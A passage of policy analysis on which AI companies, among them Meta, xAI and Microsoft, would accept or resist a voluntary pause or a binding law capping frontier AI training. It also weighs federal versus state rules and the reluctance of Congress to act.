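Meta is the most likely to refuse. Its conduct in November is weak evidence of this. Ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security, promising to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go badly wrong. Meta hadn't signed when Canada announced its own support, but neither had Google, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A company could also make these promises and still refuse to pause training.

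xAI is the hardest to predict here. Inspections might persuade Musk that his rivals were keeping their word, but he also thinks xAI could soon lead the field. An agreement that froze xAI just behind Anthropic would ask a great deal of him, and he would be more likely to accept one offered while xAI was still clearly behind and had less to give up.

Under a binding law, the firms could no longer choose whether to pause, so they would try to shape the law's terms. Meta and xAI would probably prefer capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, because thresholds would let them keep catching up. Microsoft and Amazon would also care how much the law restricted their customers, who train models on rented computers.

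They might also object to rules that differ from state to state. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. A company that could accept a single national limit might oppose a bill that let states set stricter ones.

Congress isn't close to passing such a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that there was "no consensus" among the companies on what the standards should be, and that Congress knew less about the technology than the companies did. Zuckerberg's opposition therefore has more effect than one company's refusal normally would, because politicians reluctant to act can cite it. Microsoft is the firm most likely to weaken that excuse, since Suleyman has asked for slower development and Brad Smith for stricter regulation, though Nadella hasn't yet asked Congress for a limit on speed. Musk's support for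 California's SB 1047 is little evidence of whether he would back such a limit, because that bill didn't include one.
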